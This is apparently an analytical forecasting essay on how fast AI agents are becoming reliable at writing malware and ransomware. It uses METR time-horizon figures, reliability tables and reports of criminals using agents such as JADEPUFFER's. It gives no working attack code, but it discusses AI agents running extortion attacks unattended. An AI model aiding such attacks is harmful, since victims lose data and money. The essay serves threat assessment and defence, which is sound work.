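Few of the people who doubted AI-written malware between 2023 and 2025 made testable predictions. Sophos wrote in January 2025 that criminals were not fully on board "yet", which gives no timeframe. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre was more specific in January 2024, when it forecast that AI would give only limited help with developing malware in the near term, mostly to attackers who were already capable, because the work still depended on human expertise.

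That forecast was mostly accurate for about two years. Beginners on criminal forums reported little success, and RAND's first trial found no significant gain in completed attacks. The main counterexample was the UK seller who apparently could not have written ransomware without Claude. By April 2026, when agents solved RAND's challenges with almost no human help, the forecast no longer reliably predicted what a novice could do.

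In November 2025, Netskope made the narrower judgement that code generated during an attack was still too unreliable to depend on but was improving quickly. That also looks right. Within eight months, JADEPUFFER's agent had reached its target with code it wrote during the attack, but it lost the data it was supposed to hold for ransom.

### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon, the most widely used measure of how fast agents are improving, is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts. Length is measured by how long a skilled human would need, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

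To calculate it, METR estimates how long an expert takes on each task, has the model attempt the tasks, and fits a curve to the results, as it explains in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Let *h* be the 50 percent horizon, and let *β* describe how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model's chance of completing a task of length *t* is then

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

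Rearranging this gives the formula that METR (2026) uses for the horizon at any success rate *p*:

*h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*)

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent success but only 25 minutes at 80 percent, according to METR figures quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) on the forum LessWrong. Those two numbers imply a *β* of about 0.8, which is enough to estimate the horizon at stricter success rates. The last column of the table shows how long each horizon would take to grow to 2 hours 17 minutes if it doubled every 3.6 months and *β* stayed the same.

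| Success rate | GPT-5's horizon | Time to reach 2 h 17 min |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 h 17 min | Already there |
| 80% | 25 min | 9 months |
| 90% | About 9 min | 14 months |
| 95% | About 4 min | 19 months |
| 99% | About 30 seconds | 29 months |

The last three rows are rough estimates because they extend the curve beyond the two published points, and a few faulty test tasks would be enough to distort a 99 percent horizon. METR also corrected its fitting method in March 2026, after publishing the GPT-5 figures. Still, the table shows why a model with an impressive horizon can fail often. Under these assumptions, nearly two and a half years pass between the first model that can do a job half the time and the first that almost never fails at it.

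The doubling time comes from METR's report of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The best public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. METR needed harder tasks because measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on its earlier set.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos had a horizon of three to four hours at 80 percent success in late May 2026, according to gentic.news. If *β* were the same as for GPT-5, a model with a 27-hour horizon at 50 percent success would have a horizon of about five hours at 80 percent and six minutes at 99 percent.

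Which of these figures matters depends on whether the attacker can try again. The 50 percent horizon is a reasonable guide when failures are visible and retrying is easy. But an attacker can encrypt a victim's only copy of a file just once. If the code has never been tested, the attacker depends on it working the first time, and even at 80 percent reliability, one victim in five would lose their data.

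### How far to trust the trend

The speed of improvement is better established than the time horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the same applied to the new tasks, the 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

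The doublings also don't all represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the calculations in the table less reliable, particularly for the short horizons at high success rates.

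Forecasters who used the measure have erred in both directions. When GPT-5 came out, a LessWrong commenter replying to tdo could not see how any model would have eight times its horizon by the end of 2025. The commenter was right, as the longest measured horizon in January 2026 was about five hours at 50 percent success, roughly twice GPT-5's. But in May, Claude Mythos reached a horizon of about 3 hours 20 minutes at 80 percent success, eight times GPT-5's. Early that month, a group of leading forecasters had predicted that this would take until the end of the year.

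*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes the opposite experience. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the 50 percent horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March this seemed much too low, because a new Claude model had already reached about 12 hours. The 27 hours that METR reported in November is close to the January forecast, though METR measured it on different tasks.

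### The models that criminals can get

The best open-weight models, which criminals can run privately, are some months behind the leaders, though DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's uneven benchmark scores suggest that the gap depends on the task. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a model three months behind has 56 percent of the leader's horizon, and one nine months behind has 18 percent. This is a serious handicap at any given moment, but it only delays when criminals can privately run a model with a given capability.

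Costs fall quickly too. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that reaching a given benchmark score becomes about 13 times cheaper each year. At that rate, the agents that solved RAND's challenges for less than $20 would cost about $1.50 a year later. Cheaper retries do little about silent errors, but a criminal can spend the savings on having an agent test its code more thoroughly.

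### Reasons to expect a lasting limit

METR measures its horizon mainly on tasks that a computer can mark. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but when they tested leading agents on open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

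METR found a similar weakness when it added tasks that require judgement. Its staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Extortion also involves judgement. Attackers have to decide how much a victim can afford, whether its negotiator is bluffing, and whether a system that looks valuable is a decoy, and they get no error message when they decide wrongly.

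Agents also do worse in real workplaces than the benchmarks suggest. According to OpenAI's own figures, reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on work from Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

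The writer and investor Ramez Naam has tried to measure the gap between benchmark results and real work. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Naam used data published by OpenAI and Google to calculate 80 percent horizons on real work of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Benchmark-based estimates for the same models are 33 and 41 times higher, respectively. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) adds that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than those estimates would predict.

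The comparison is imperfect because the higher figures are extrapolated from a separate index of AI capabilities rather than measured by METR, and because some of the tasks that employees gave to agents may have been impossible. For a criminal, a victim's network is at least as unfamiliar and untidy as a company's internal software, which favours Naam's lower figures. But a data thief can abandon a difficult victim and try another, while an OpenAI researcher needs a particular job done.

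Adoption may also lag behind capability. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that people are slow to adopt AI where mistakes have serious consequences. Some of the reasons don't apply to criminals, who need no regulator's approval and don't worry about being sued. But an established ransomware group has reason to be cautious because it has a reputation and a working product to lose. Small-time criminals evidently have less reason for caution, since forum users took up Claude for coding at about the same time as the software industry.

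Finally, novices may gain less from better models than one would expect from the scores. As models improve, a growing share of the remaining faults are ones the model's own checks didn't catch, and a novice is unlikely to catch them either. Users may also check a program less carefully if it fails one time in fifty than if it fails every other time, because they have learned to trust it.

### Reasons to expect a short one

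The distinction that Kapoor and colleagues draw also supports the opposite conclusion, because much of the technical work in extortion is verifiable. An attacker can check whether a login worked and whether stolen data arrived. Even recovery, where JADEPUFFER's first agent failed, can be verified by comparing the restored file with the original. Silent errors in recovery persist because nobody checks for them, not because checking requires rare judgement. An agent that routinely tested its own work would catch many of them without its user ever noticing.

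Models are also improving fastest at verifiable work. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and pointed out that developers can easily train models on such tasks because a computer can check the answers. Models can therefore get better at programming even if their judgement doesn't improve.

The weakness in judgement may not last either. According to Faisal, a year ago METR rated every model "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations, and it now rates Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". METR has only a few tasks of this kind, so nobody can say how fast models are improving at them.

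People can also make up for models' unreliability. An attacker can choose the tasks and leave only the retries to a model, as the 3AM affiliate apparently did. This requires a model that is good at visible, repeatable work, which current models already are. One skilled developer who tests a program properly can supply it to hundreds of criminals who could not have tested it themselves. JADEPUFFER's operator had switched to saved encryption software within about three weeks of the first report, so a fault that ruins one attack may not hold the same criminal back for long.

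### What would still limit extortion if the code were perfect

Suppose an extortionist attacks 100 companies, 20 of which would pay if the software worked. If faults lose one payment in ten, the extortionist collects 18 ransoms. Perfect code would raise that to 20. But if the share of companies willing to pay then fell to 15 percent, the extortionist would collect only 15 ransoms, fewer than with the faulty code. Clop, a competent group, has already seen its payments disappear while its data thefts kept succeeding.

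Better defences also reduce attackers' income. Even flawless ransomware gives an attacker little power over a company with good backups. Defenders can also use agents to find weaknesses and watch their networks. If defenders improve as fast as attackers, more reliable attack code might produce no more successful break-ins.

Competition would reduce whatever gain remained for criminals. Once every criminal can generate reliable ransomware, having it is no longer an advantage. Ransomware services would have to charge affiliates less, and more groups would compete for the same victims. Forum users already complain that AI has made programming easier without making it more profitable. Lower ransomware prices would not help victims, who might suffer more attacks as criminals tried to make up for lost income.

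An extortionist also has to turn cryptocurrency into spendable money without revealing who received it. Bitcoin payments are public, so investigators can often follow them. Code can automate transfers, but the criminal usually still needs an exchange or a person willing to accept suspicious money, and both can cooperate with the police. Police can also seize servers even when the software on them works well, as they did with LockBit's in 2024. These limits reduce profit more than damage, since a victim's files stay inaccessible even if the attacker can't spend the ransom.

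### Expectations for each kind of attacker

Novices have the most to gain from more reliable code. During 2027, faulty code will probably stop being the usual reason thefts fail for novices who use agents, and getting caught, picking poor targets or not getting paid will matter more. Their encryption software will improve more slowly. By the arithmetic in the table, the best models would reach 95 percent reliability around the middle of 2028 on jobs they completed half the time in November 2026, and open-weight models would do so some months later. Agents that test file recovery without being asked would bring that date forward. Until then, some novices will keep releasing ransomware that can't restore files, though the sensible ones will buy or rent ransomware instead.

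Skilled individuals can test generated code and throw away what doesn't work, so unreliability already mostly just slows them down, and it will slow them less as the models improve.

Organised groups are the least affected, because they already have existing software and people to maintain it. They will probably use agents first for searching networks, sorting stolen data and other work in which a mistake is easy to spot or does little harm, and change their encryption programs last. If their income falls over the next two years, police action and victims refusing to pay are more likely causes than bad code.

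Unattended agents will probably remain unreliable the longest, since they have to complete every stage, make the judgements that models are worst at, and detect their own silent errors. If METR's trend continues, agents would reach 99 percent reliability on jobs as long as 27 hours in 2029, though Naam's figures suggest that it could take longer on real networks. Criminals may not wait for that, because an operator who spends a few dollars on each attempt can make money from an agent that fails most of the time. Some of those failures will destroy files that victims can't recover even if they pay.
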